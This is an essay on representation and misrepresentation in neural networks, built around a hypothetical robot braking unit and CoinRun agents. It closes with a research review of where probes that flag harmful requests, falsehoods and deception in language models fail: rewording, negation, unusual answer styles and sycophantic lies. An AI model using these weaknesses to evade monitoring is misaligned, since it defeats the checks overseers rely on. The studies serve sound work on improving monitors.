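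On this view, the CoinRun network represents numbers. It takes in pixel values and calculates scores for possible moves. To explain why this worked in training, we add that the coin was always at the right-hand end. "The agent thinks the coin is there" and "the agent wants to get to the end" both summarize this explanation. We can choose whichever is more useful without assuming that the network contains a belief or a goal.

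Egan's view explains why a company can reasonably say "pedestrian detector" in one report and "orange detector" in another. But on this view, whether the cone produced a false representation depends on which summary we choose. That may be acceptable for a summary, but it probably won't satisfy people who want to know what the controller itself got wrong.

Facchin argues that even the mathematical contents are less definite than Egan needs. Suppose a device adds two numbers from 1 to 9. If we interpret its states as numbers, it calculates that 7 + 9 = 16. But we could interpret the same states as American presidents in order of office, in which case it goes from Jackson and Harrison to Lincoln. If all that matters is that we can consistently match states to contents, both interpretations work. So the fact that we can interpret a network as representing numbers isn't enough to show that it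 does.

He also argues that we need ordinary content to explain some mistakes. His main example is adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, such as a panda that gets labeled "gibbon". If we describe the network only as a function from numbers to numbers, it has computed the same function as always. We need to mention pandas and gibbons to say that anything went wrong. Egan could reply that this explains why we call the output a mistake but not how the network produced it. She could say the same about the coin, since a complete account of the network's calculations would explain, without mentioning coins, why the agent ran right.

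### Do deep networks meet Ramsey's demand?

Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, argues that deep networks do represent the world. He accepts that reliable activation isn't enough for representation, since cells in the pancreas respond reliably to blood sugar without representing it in the way that brains represent things. His case depends on how the networks' internal states reflect the structure of the world. In networks that recognise objects, earlier layers respond to simple features such as edges, and later layers to more complex ones such as the faces of dogs. This hierarchy works because objects have parts, which have simpler parts of their own.

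Poldrack thinks that any system that behaves intelligently in the world needs something like this. Two pixels, each with 256 possible shades of grey, have 65,536 combinations. The photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels, so no network could store the right response to every possible image of that size. Networks with tens of millions of adjustable parameters still recognise objects in new photographs, so they must be using regularities in how the world produces images.

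This is a good argument against the idea that a deep network is just a table of memorised responses, but it doesn't show that every state in the network is a representation. A controller could avoid memorising street scenes by braking whenever a frame contained enough orange pixels. That uses a regularity in the training frames but still looks like a reflex. The argument is more persuasive for the parts of the CoinRun agent that handle obstacles. The agent succeeded on layouts it had never seen, so it may well represent pits, monsters and platforms even if it represents neither the coin nor a goal.

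Poldrack also points out that representations can do their job when the thing they represent is absent. In one experiment, researchers stimulated cells in a mouse's visual cortex, and the mouse behaved as if it saw something that wasn't there. He thinks this is hard to explain without representations. But an electric shock can also make a muscle contract by activating a nerve, and on Ward's account the nerve is only a trigger. The evidence for representation is stronger when a system activates the state itself and then uses it, as people do when they imagine or remember things.

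Poldrack judges misrepresentation by what the network's training optimised. If training minimised errors in classifying images, then classifying a panda as a gibbon is an error by that standard, and we don't need to worry that "gibbon" really means "gibbon or altered panda". Hutto and Myin could accept this standard and still deny that the network made a false claim. The standard is also harder to apply to CoinRun, because training rewarded reaching the coin without ever distinguishing it from the place beside the wall.

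Ward mentions several other philosophers who think Ramsey dismisses receptors too quickly. Robert Rupert, for example, holds that detectors can be representations when they are part of a cognitive system. On this view, whether the braking unit represents anything depends on what the rest of the controller can do, as well as on the unit's connection to the brake. A unit that is only a relay in a simple braking circuit might be a representation in a robot that plans routes and remembers where people were.

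*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a conference abstract, calls it unlikely that our best theories of representation in living things apply to current AI systems without changes. Apart from the familiar questions about training and human-made data, it mentions that most of these systems are software without a body. It calls modified theories more plausible, although it is not yet clear which modifications would work.

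### Where a reflex ends

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) contrasts representations with reflexes, in which a stimulus automatically produces a response. He proposes that a state represents a feature if it meets four conditions. Two of them, which resemble Harding's criteria, are that the state carries information about the feature and that the system can use that information. The other two are that using the information lets the system behave robustly with respect to the feature, so that small changes in conditions don't disrupt the behaviour, and that the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

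Yetman's conditions apply only to descriptive representations, and he doesn't claim that every representation must meet them. They are still useful for the delivery robot. Its braking unit carries information about pedestrians in the training frames, but a change of clothes can make the robot drive towards a pedestrian, so the unit doesn't support robust behaviour towards pedestrians. If the unit still responds to orange vests in shade, at a distance and partly behind a car, it may support robust behaviour towards orange things, and so meet the conditions for representing them.

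Behaviour can be robust without being successful. Yetman imagines someone who has a good map of Toronto but consistently lines it up the wrong way round, and so reliably gets lost. A controller could similarly represent a coin's location accurately but use that representation badly. So missing the coin doesn't show that the CoinRun agent has no representation of where it is. We would need to find out whether any of the agent's behaviour depends on such a representation.

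It is hard to draw a precise boundary between reflexes and flexible behaviour because we can describe any reflex as flexible if we look closely enough. For example, the heart can beat at 80 or 90 beats per minute, and someone could call these two different behaviours that both circulate blood. Ward suggests that we might count behaviours as different only when the difference matters to the explanation we want, or only when the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently. Under the first test, whether something is a representation depends on our interests. The second would be more objective, but Ward acknowledges that nobody has worked it out in detail.

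A simple reflex still differs clearly from more capable controllers. Suppose one delivery robot brakes whenever its camera picks up enough orange. A second recognises the same pedestrian from different distances and in different light, and can brake, steer or wait depending on the traffic. A third detects a pedestrian walking behind a parked van and slows down before it reaches the far side of the van, although its camera no longer shows anyone. The third robot slows down even if the pedestrian has turned back and is no longer coming.

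We can explain the first robot's behaviour by tracing the path from orange light to the brake. The second robot is a borderline case, and how we classify it may depend on how its recognition and its choice of action are connected. The third robot slows down although the street ahead looks empty, so the camera image doesn't explain its behaviour. We need to mention an internal state that keeps track of the pedestrian, and it is natural to call this state false if the pedestrian has gone. The feedforward CoinRun agents could not keep track of a coin that had left the screen.

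## How can one test what a controller's state represents?

To find out what its robot's braking unit represents, a company can begin with a cue-conflict test, which requires only new images and a record of when the unit fires. The engineers make images that contain something orange, a pedestrian, both, or neither. Each hypothesis about what triggers the unit predicts a pattern of firing across these four kinds of image.

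| Frame | If "orange thing" | If "pedestrian" | If "pedestrian or orange cone" | If "pedestrian in orange" | What the unit does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an orange vest | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Orange cone, no pedestrian | Fires | Silent | Fires | Silent | Fires |
| Pedestrian in grey | Silent | Fires | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| Empty street, nothing orange | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

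The original training frames were all like the top or bottom row, where the four hypotheses make the same prediction. Their predictions differ in the middle rows, where only "orange thing" matches the unit's activity.

Four kinds of frame allow only 16 patterns of firing and silence, so many hypotheses fit the same pattern. "Pedestrian in orange, or orange cone" also fits every row, and the engineers would need a frame showing an orange balloon or a crate of oranges to rule it out. They also have to make sure nothing else differs between the rows. CoinRun, for example, exists in two slightly different versions, and only the original draws grey squares in the top left of the screen. Someone who trains an agent on the original and then moves the coin in the other version has changed the display as well as the coin's position.

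Real units rarely respond so cleanly. If a unit fired on 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of the frames in the four rows, both cues would affect its firing. Orange would raise its average firing rate from 25% to 75%, and a pedestrian would raise it from 35% to 65%.

This identifies what triggers the unit, but Millikan and Neander could accept every entry in the table and still disagree about the cone. An experimenter has to change the unit itself to get evidence about its role in the controller.

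### Harding's interventions

Probes can test whether a state carries information about a property, which is the first of Harding's three criteria. Her main contribution is to propose experiments on a network's activations that test the other two, whether the network uses that information and whether the state can misrepresent the property.

Harding divides a network into an upstream part, which turns an input into an activation, and a downstream part, which turns the activation into an output. In the robot, the upstream part runs from the camera to the unit and the downstream part runs from the unit to the brake. In most networks, we can follow every calculation in the downstream part and still not know how it decodes information about pedestrians. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the ways it might decode that information. She counts only probes that succeed and are plausible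 stand-ins, for instance because they are linear and no larger than they need to be. Nobody can check every such probe, so she suggests training several and treating them as a sample.

She then defines three interventions:

- An ablate intervention makes the probes less certain about a property. If the output gets worse as a result, the system was using the information.
- A modify intervention moves the probes' predictions towards an answer that the experimenter chooses. An explanation of the network predicts how the output should change.
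- A correct intervention is a modify intervention in which the chosen answer is the true one. If the output improves, the state was misrepresenting the property.

All three must leave the probes' predictions about other properties roughly as they were, which Harding calls the control condition. Write h for the activation, a(h) for the activation after the intervention, g for any admissible probe for the property, and g′ for a probe for some other property. Then

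- ablate requires H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)),
- modify requires D(q ‖ g(a(h))) < D(q ‖ g(h)),
- the control condition requires D(g′(h) ‖ g′(a(h))) ≈ 0.

Here H is the uncertainty in a prediction, q is the chosen answer, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

The output also has to change "in an expected way". In an example Harding credits to a referee, a language model chooses a verb to follow "the man with the children". If we remove information about whether the subject is singular, the model should no longer reliably choose "is" over "are". If it switches to "was" instead, we have disturbed something other than that information.

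Now let the braking unit take any value from 0 to 1, with the robot braking harder as the value rises. Suppose the pedestrian probe gives "pedestrian" a probability of 99% when the value is 1, 50% when it is 0.5, and 1% when it is 0.

| Intervention | Frame | Change to the unit | Probability of "pedestrian" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate | Pedestrian in a vest | 1 to 0.5 | 99% to 50% | The robot brakes half as hard |
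| Modify, towards "pedestrian" | Empty street | 0 to 1 | 1% to 99% | The robot brakes |
| Correct | Orange cone | 1 to 0 | 99% to 1% | The robot drives on |
| Correct | Pedestrian in grey | 0 to 1 | 1% to 99% | The robot brakes |

The ablation raises the probe's uncertainty from 0.08 to 1 bit, and the robot brakes less firmly for a person, as we would expect if it used the unit to detect people. At the cone, the correct intervention reduces the distance between the probe's prediction and the truth from 6.64 to 0.01 bits, and the robot no longer stops unnecessarily. So the unit seems to misrepresent the cone as a pedestrian.

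### When two properties share one unit

The table leaves out the control condition, which every intervention in it fails. A probe for "orange thing ahead", trained on the same original frames, gives the same probabilities as the pedestrian probe. Setting the unit to 0 at the cone corrects the prediction about pedestrians but makes the prediction about orange things false.

If we start with orange as the property instead, the ablate and modify results look the same, but the correct intervention has no error to fix, because the cone is orange and the grey coat isn't. Whether the unit misrepresents the cone therefore depends on which property we test it for.

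Harding suggests that there may be no fact of the matter about which of two properties a network represents if the two occurred together in training and no intervention can change the information about one without changing the information about the other. She mentions that running the intervention on inputs that have one property but not the other might resolve this.

For the braking unit, we could use equal numbers of all four kinds of frame from the cue-conflict test. The unit then fires on half the frames with a pedestrian and half the frames without one, so a probe reading the unit can't detect pedestrians better than guessing, and "pedestrian ahead" fails the information criterion. "Orange thing ahead" passes, because the unit carries one full bit of information about whether something orange is ahead. The unit's content is therefore indeterminate on the training frames but "orange thing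 ahead" on this balanced set. The result depends on which frames make up the task, and Harding's method leaves that choice to the experimenter. She says her criteria don't amount to a full theory of content.

Her method is more informative when a controller has separate states for the two properties. Imagine a larger network in which one direction in activation space responds to orange and another responds to human outlines, and in which

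braking force = 0.9 × orange + 0.1 × outline.

Probes would easily find both properties. But if an experimenter ablates the outline direction on a frame with a pedestrian in a vest, moving it from 1 to 0.5, the force falls only from 1 to 0.95. The same change to the orange direction reduces the force to 0.55. The controller therefore hardly uses its good information about people when it sets the force.

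The robot's failure with the pedestrian in grey is now of a different kind. The outline direction correctly has the value 1 and the orange direction correctly has the value 0, but the robot barely brakes. The state is accurate, so the fault is in the weights, which give the outline direction too little influence on braking.

Experimenters can only approximate these interventions. In one common method, they train a linear probe, delete the direction it relies on, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. Harding notes that this can also delete information about other properties, and that a non-linear probe may still recover the information it was meant to remove. Another method adjusts the activation in small steps that reduce the probe's error. Harding proposes adding a penalty for any change in the predictions of other probes. A random change of the same size is a sensible comparison, because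 it shows how much disturbance to expect from the size of the change alone. Changes to early layers are the hardest to interpret, because later layers may compensate for them, or the altered activation may be one the network never normally produces.

### Does a test for misrepresentation add anything?

Harding includes the third criterion because correct representations should explain success and incorrect ones should explain failure. Yetman leaves it out of his conditions, arguing that neither correctness nor incorrectness explains these outcomes alone. A driver can get lost with an accurate map by holding it the wrong way round, and a map that is right only about the highways is good enough for someone who stays on them. He adds that knowledge is a representational state even though it can't be false.

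The point about knowledge is the weakest. If I know there is milk in the fridge, I am in a state that could have been wrong. If someone had finished the milk, the same state would have been a false belief instead of knowledge.

Yetman seems right that the criterion is a poor filter. It requires only that error be possible in principle. Even "pedestrian or orange cone ahead", the very content we hoped to exclude, meets that requirement, because a stain on the lens could make the unit fire at an empty street. The criterion therefore does little to diagnose what the unit represents.

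The correct intervention is more useful than the criterion behind it because we can use it to find where a failure began. If correcting a state repairs the behaviour, the fault was in the state. The upside-down map has no errors to correct, so the fault must be in how the driver reads it. The two-direction controller fails in the same way when it encounters the pedestrian in grey. Yetman's examples show that accuracy and success don't always go together, which is a reason to test for accuracy separately.

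The highway map reveals a problem with Harding's definition, under which a state misrepresents a property if and only if correcting the state improves the output. Redrawing the side streets wouldn't help a driver who never uses them, so the definition implies that the map doesn't misrepresent them for that journey. The robot that stops at a cone beside an open trench is a worse case. If the unit means "pedestrian ahead", it is wrong about the cone, but correcting it would send the robot into the trench. Harding says elsewhere in the paper that incorrect representations usually, but not always, make performance worse. It therefore seems better to treat an improvement as evidence of misrepresentation than as part of its definition.

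Yetman also objects that Harding ties each representation to a single task. A map of Toronto should help explain any journey across the city, not only the trip from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. This suggests running the interventions on several of a controller's tasks. If the same state guides braking, steering and a warning light, and correcting it repairs all three, there is much stronger evidence that it represents something.

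### A simple algorithm with an error, or a messy one without

The interventions described so far test one state at a time. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Harding and Thomas Icard describe how to test a hypothesis about a whole algorithm by checking whether changes to the network have the same effects as matching changes to a simpler model of it.

Their main example is a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike in being "same" or "different". Two diamonds and two smiling faces get a yes, as do two mismatched pairs, but one matched and one mismatched pair get a no. A small circuit solves the puzzle in three comparisons:

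- B₁ is 1 if the first two objects match, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if the last two objects match, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1, meaning yes, if B₁ equals B₂, and 0 otherwise.

A neural network can carry out the same algorithm without a single unit that corresponds to B₁. In the network they build by hand, one hidden unit computes the larger of 0 and x₁ − x₂, and another computes the larger of 0 and x₂ − x₁, where the numbers x₁ and x₂ stand for the first two objects. Both units are 0 if the objects match, and exactly one is positive if they don't. Together these two units serve as B₁, and another two serve as B₂.

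To test this, an experimenter could run the network on the objects 1, 1, 0, 0, where both pairs match and the answer is yes, and then on 1, 1, 1, 0, where the last pair doesn't match. The experimenter then repeats the first run, but replaces the two hidden values for the last pair with those from the second run. This corresponds to changing B₂ from 1 to 0 in the circuit, so the answer should change to no. If the network's answer changes as the circuit's does for every such swap, the circuit is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning it leaves out detail but gets the causes and effects right.

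We can also use a swap to cause an error on purpose. If both faces are smiling and we set B₂ to 0, which it should be only when the faces differ, the final answer is wrong. But Harding warns that swaps are limited as a way to correct errors. If we try to correct the robot's state at the cone by copying in its state from an empty street, we assume that the controller represents the empty street accurately, which is part of what we want to find out.

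In a network that had learned the puzzle by ordinary training, researchers found no group of hidden units that acted as B₁ or B₂. They found the circuit only after rotating the axes of a hidden layer's activation space, so the vehicles were directions across many units.

This kind of evidence goes beyond a match between outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. A list of right answers could be behaviourally faithful to the puzzle-solving network, but it would have no step corresponding to the network's comparison of the first two objects.

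Trained networks seldom match a simple algorithm perfectly. Suppose a network matches the circuit except on one mismatched pair, which puts it into the state it normally enters for matching pairs, so it gives the wrong answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard think it natural to say that the network misrepresents that pair as matching. But they point out that the network perfectly implements a second circuit, in which B₂ is replaced by a variable that is 1 for matching pairs and also for this one mismatched pair.

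This is the disjunction problem again. The variable in the first circuit means "same" and is sometimes false, while the one in the second means "same, or that odd pair" and is always true. The second circuit also describes the network's causal structure more accurately, so accuracy can't be the reason to prefer the first. The three philosophers write that misrepresentation in such states seems to depend on prioritizing some abstractions over others that may fit better.

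They suggest two possible reasons for doing so. The first, an idea they take from Buckner, is that a larger system may treat the odd response as an error and tend to correct it. In that case the simple circuit is an ideal that the network moves towards. The second is that the simple circuit may be a better guide to what the network will do next.

The appeal to correction gives a clear answer only while the controller is learning. If the training data include the 20 cone frames with the label "don't brake", training keeps penalizing the response to cones, which is a reason to treat that response as an error. Training on the original data did not penalize it, and a frozen controller is no longer being trained at all.

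Simplicity is harder to assess, so it helps to measure it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat good explanations as a kind of compression, and we can count the bits needed to record when the braking unit fired on the 10,020 frames. If the rule is "fires at pedestrians", we also have to list the 20 exceptions. There are about 2²⁰⁵ ways to choose 20 frames out of 10,020, so the list takes about 205 bits. Adding the words "or orange cone" to the rule adds about 120 bits in ordinary text encoding and makes the list unnecessary. The rule "fires at orange things" needs neither the list nor the extra words.

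If the unit had instead misfired on one strange frame out of 10,001, recording that exception would take about 13 bits, fewer than almost any clause describing it. Simplicity therefore supports treating rare, irregular misfires as errors, but not the robot's stops at cones, which follow a regular pattern that a short rule can include. The number of bits depends on the language we use, and would be different in a language with no word for "orange". But only a rather contrived language would make "pedestrian, with these 20 exceptions" the simplest description of a unit that responds to orange.

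Prediction leads to the same result. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who has solved the puzzle with shapes and faces and then sees arrows that point up or down. If the child has learned the general algorithm, it should work for arrows too. For the robot, "orange thing ahead" correctly predicts what the unit will do when the robot meets a balloon or a grey coat, and "pedestrian ahead" doesn't. So their two tie-breakers can give different answers for the same unit, since correction may favour the target while simplicity favours the proxy.

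Searching too hard for a preferred algorithm can also mislead. Geiger, Harding and Icard report a theorem by Sutter and colleagues which implies that, under fairly weak conditions, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task if we allow arbitrarily complicated translations between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. A company determined to find a "pedestrian" variable in its controller could therefore succeed in principle. Such translations are very hard to find in practice, and most researchers allow only simple ones, such as rotations. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that even the contrived cases count as implementation, but they deny that these cases explain much. A variable found on one set of inputs is more credible if it also predicts the network's behaviour on others.

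### Experiments on game-playing agents

Researchers have applied most of these methods to language models, but some have also looked inside controllers. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues studied an agent trained to play CoinRun. They combined attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network contributed to an output, with a technique that summarises the activity of many units as a few features. These features detected objects in the game, and the researchers could then trace how each detected object affected the agent's choice of moves and its estimate of future reward.

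They used this to go through the agent's failures step by step. In one case, the agent failed because something briefly hid an obstacle from view. If the agent chose each move from the current screen alone, it may have had no state representing the obstacle at that moment, rather than a false one. To call the failure a misrepresentation, we would have to show that the rest of the network treated the inactive obstacle feature as a sign that the way was clear.

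Hilton and colleagues also found what they call hallucinations, in which the agent's network detected a feature that wasn't there. These are better candidates for misrepresentation than the stop at the cone, because the feature normally occurs with a certain kind of object and the network uses it, but on these occasions the object is absent. If the misfires are rare and have nothing obvious in common, saying that the feature means "this object" is simpler than saying that it means "this object, or a pattern that looks like it to the network", and predicts the next case at least as well. One could test this directly by correcting the feature on those frames. If the agent's estimate of reward then became more accurate, Harding's definition would count the hallucination as a misrepresentation.

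Attribution maps are weaker evidence without interventions. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses two kinds of attribution map to compare five CoinRun agents, each with a different learning method. It also includes pictures that a separate kind of network reconstructs from a compressed internal code. A good reconstruction shows that the code preserved information about the scene, and a map suggests which parts of the scene mattered. Neither shows what the agent would have done without a particular piece of information, which an ablation tests.

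*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) showed that editing a maze-solving agent's activations can redirect it. This resembles Harding's modify intervention. If an experimenter can choose a destination, edit a state accordingly and have the agent go there, then the state helps control where the agent goes and doesn't merely correlate with it.

It is less clear whether such an edit gives the agent a false description, "the cheese is there", or a new instruction, "go there". Chalmers raises this problem for interpretability in general. Even if we know that a system represents some proposition, we may not know whether the system believes it, has it as a goal, assigns it a probability or is only supposing it. He argues that interpretability research should aim to identify these attitudes as well as concepts, because a system that believes a war has started is very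 different from one that has a war as its goal.

Another game provides a way to tell the two apart. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes an agent for Heist, a maze game in which the player must collect blue, green and red keys in that order, opening a door with each, before reaching a gem. The agent's network has 5 convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, while the design it simplifies has 15. The researchers modeled their work on the maze study and hoped that studying one small network closely would be worthwhile. They consider replication in other games and network designs the most important next step.

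Heist is useful because the green key is on the map before it becomes the agent's next target. An experimenter could look for a state that tracks the green key's position throughout the level. If editing that state had no effect until the agent had the blue key, but redirected the agent afterwards, the state would probably be a description that the agent uses when needed. A state that became active only when the green key was next, and always sent the agent to the place it specified, would look more like an instruction.

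Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can also rule out one alternative to representation, which is that a controller only looks up memorised responses. Yetman describes a test of this on the board-game network Othello-GPT, which at its best made legal moves 99.99% of the time. Researchers retrained it on data that lacked a quarter of the game's possible continuations. On games that included them, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, which a table of memorised games couldn't do. Yetman cautions that such success doesn't necessarily prove representation, and it doesn't settle what the controller's state represents.

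### Where a premise about function has to come in

The two CoinRun agents described earlier have identical weights, but one came from a program that rewarded the coin and the other from a program that rewarded the place beside the wall. Every probe, ablation, correction and swap gives the same result on both. If Millikan and Shea are right that training history can give the agents' states different contents, no experiment on the networks can reveal the difference, and an experimenter would have to look at the reward code.

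The interventions have this problem too, because they already depend on a judgement about function. Harding defines a task as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is, and she stipulates both. The delivery company and the warehouse that bought the same controller to stop its trolleys at orange cones both carry out the same correction at a cone, setting the unit from 1 to 0 so that the probe no longer predicts a pedestrian.

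| | Delivery company | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine does after the correction | Drives past the cone | Drives past the cone |
| Is that better or worse? | Better, because it was an unnecessary stop | Worse, because the cone marks a spill |
| Does the test count the firing as a misrepresentation? | Yes | No |

The physical result is the same in both columns, but the verdicts differ because the two companies want the machine to do different things. We could score the outputs by the original training labels, but those labels also reflect a decision about what the controller was for, and none of them covered a cone without a pedestrian.

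Leaving function out and assigning whatever content best fits the experimental results also relies on a premise, that a state's content is whatever it in fact responds to. On this approach, the braking unit's content would be "orange thing ahead". But if we apply the premise consistently, even the firing caused by a stained lens is not an error, because the unit does respond to stains. Neander counts that firing as an error only because she thinks the unit has the function of responding to orange things in the world.

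Once someone states what a unit is for, engineers can use the experiments to answer much more specific questions. Suppose the delivery company says that the braking unit is for signalling that a pedestrian is present, and its robot stops at a cone. If setting the unit to 0 makes the robot drive on, the false signal caused the stop. If the robot still stops, something else in the controller is also responding to the cone.

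## What changes for someone who labels or audits such a controller?

Suppose the delivery company hires an outside auditor who has never seen the robot's training data. She starts with the manual, which gives the braking unit a label. The label "fires on orange" would describe only what triggers the unit, whereas "pedestrian detector" would lead her to expect that it responds to people in general and that the path is clear when it doesn't fire.

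| Situation | Expected under "pedestrian detector" | Expected under "fires on orange" |
|---|---|---|
| Road crew in orange vests | Robot brakes | Robot brakes |
| Row of orange cones | Robot drives on | Robot brakes |
| Pedestrian in grey | Robot brakes | Robot drives on |
| Pedestrian in an orange vest, camera in black-and-white night mode | Robot brakes | Robot drives on |

If the robot meets 400 pedestrians a day on a new route, 5% of them in orange, and passes 60 orange cones, an auditor who trusts the label "pedestrian detector" expects 400 stops, all for people. An auditor who trusts the label "fires on orange" expects 80 stops, 60 for cones and 20 for pedestrians, and expects the unit not to respond to the other 380 pedestrians.

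The label also affects which tests she runs. If she believes the unit detects pedestrians, she might test it in rain, at long range and in crowds, with company staff playing the pedestrians. If the staff have to wear orange vests on the test track, the robot will pass every time. Someone who started with the label "fires on orange" would have tested it with a pedestrian in a grey coat on the first day.

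"Pedestrian detector" is still a reasonable name if the engineers use it to record what the unit is for, but readers may take it as a description of what the unit does. One reader of *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* suggests that when researchers call part of a language model a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, the name is shorthand for predictions about what they would observe if they removed the feature and asked about the bridge, or amplified it and asked about something else. If the company wrote such predictions beside each label, the auditor could check them without first deciding what the unit means.

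### One meaning with errors, or several meanings?

Researchers call a unit or direction polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The dialogue argues that some directions that seem polysemantic have one meaning and sometimes misrepresent the input. One speaker imagines a network that cleans up noisy pictures and has a direction in activation space for horses. Given a picture of a cow at night, the network activates this direction and cleans up the picture as if it showed a horse. A researcher who records what activates the direction will find horses and some cows, and may conclude that it has two meanings even if it means only "horse". To find out, the speaker says, researchers would have to examine what training optimised the direction for, as well as what it does now.

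Another reader objects that the researcher chose too narrow a label by considering only physical things, such as horses and cows. On this view, every picture that activates the direction looks like a horse to the network, including the cow at night, so the label "looks like a horse" fits all of them and the network has made no mistake. The reader admits that better labels may be hard to find, especially if a network is cleverer than the people studying it.

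The disagreement matters when someone scores an explanation of a feature, usually by checking how well the explanation predicts when the feature fires. Suppose the horse direction fires on 1,000 pictures, 940 of horses and 60 of cows at night.

| View of the 60 cow pictures | Result for the label "horse" | What the researcher should do next |
|---|---|---|
| The network made mistakes | No penalty, but a 6% error rate for the network | Look for evidence in training and use that the direction is for horses |
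| The label is too narrow | 94% of firings fit | Try a wider label, which could fit 100% |
| The measuring tool distorted the feature | No score yet | Measure again with another method |

The third possibility is that what looks like misrepresentation is mismeasurement. Researchers often extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. If a "cat" feature found this way also fires on raccoons, the fault may lie in how the autoencoder was trained, while the network's own cat detector works correctly. Or the network may misclassify raccoons at one layer and correct the error at a later one. In either case, it would be a mistake to report that the whole network confuses raccoons with cats.

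Both main readings can make a label too easy to defend. Under the first, an engineer could keep any label by counting every exception as the network's mistake. "Pedestrian detector" would then count as correct even on a street where the unit fired only at cones. Under the second, if "looks like a horse" just means "activates this direction", the label fits every firing automatically and predicts nothing. It needs a description that someone could apply to a new picture, such as "large four-legged outline with no visible horns".

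A sensible compromise is to report two numbers, how well the label predicts the unit's firing and how often the supposed content is true when the unit fires. On the new route, "orange thing ahead" predicts all 80 firings. If the unit means "pedestrian ahead", only 20 of the 80 firings are true. The first number helps the auditor predict what the robot will do. The second measures a kind of error, but only if the auditor has independent grounds for thinking the unit is about pedestrians.

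A part of the network may also have no tidy meaning. Another reader points out that training puts pressure on the network's output, not necessarily on each part. A network could recognise objects perfectly with parts that respond to, say, "horse, or cow at night, or submarine", as long as it had enough of them and combined them well. So a researcher shouldn't assume that every odd response is an error.

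### Probes that flag lies and harmful requests

Some companies monitor language models with probes that flag harmful requests, false statements or deception. A probe is also a trained classifier, so it can respond to a proxy as the braking controller does. If all the deceptive examples in its training data share a format or tone, the probe may learn to detect that format or tone instead of deception.

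Most studies score probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example, such as a lie, above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that gets everything backwards scores 0.

Researchers have identified some of the proxies for harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were at least 98% accurate on data like their training data. They then had a language model replace only the harmful part of each request with something innocent, changing a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When the researchers also rephrased the innocent requests from two of the datasets, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, which suggests that the probes had learned how harmful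 requests are usually worded. The probes also raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. On collections of harmful requests that the probes hadn't trained on, accuracy fell by 56 to 99 percentage points.

Truth probes have a similar history. In 2024 Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier truth probes failed on sentences with "not" added. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined this failure layer by layer in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." In some early layers, the probes were nearly perfect on such sentences but scored about 0 on negated ones, classifying the true ones as false and the false ones as true. A probe that checked only whether the city and country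 belong together would produce the same result. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way handled both kinds of sentence.

This encouraging result doesn't extend to every kind of truth. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a country. It scored 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so information about the truth of those statements was present, but the first probe missed it.

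Deception is harder still, because researchers have to get a model to deceive before they can train a probe to detect it. Kumar (2026) did this in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* by instructing Google's Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. Probes distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.998, but in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had answered correctly anyway. In the two models where Kumar checked, the probes flagged these correct answers as reliably as the false ones. The probes therefore seem to detect the instruction to answer falsely, though Kumar allows that they could be detecting an intention to deceive.

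The same probes often failed when the models also had to answer in an unusual style, such as a pirate's or a poet's. The average AUROC for the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, was 0.485, no better than guessing. Kumar attributes this to narrow training data, because a probe trained on four of the styles scored 0.983 on four others. However, that test used a different layer of the network, where a probe trained without the added styles already scored 0.921 on the same test styles. The choice of layer may therefore explain more of the recovery than the added styles do.

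*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) describes a cue-conflict test for truth probes. In ordinary data, true statements are also what a user expects to hear. The test separates the two by telling a model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement goes against expectations and counts as a lie. A probe that followed only truth or only expectation should score near one end of the scale. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored above 0.95 on their own kind of data but about 0.55 on this test, so they apparently followed neither consistently. They did about as badly on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Probes trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them.

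Here too, the probe may be reading information that the model doesn't use. When the researchers altered activations along the general direction, the model's answers became slightly worse, whereas altering them along directions specific to one kind of truth could make it favour correct answers. Probes trained on other kinds of truth also detected sycophantic lies better in the original Llama models than in versions trained further as chat assistants (0.74 against 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model). A company that retrains its model should therefore test its probes again.

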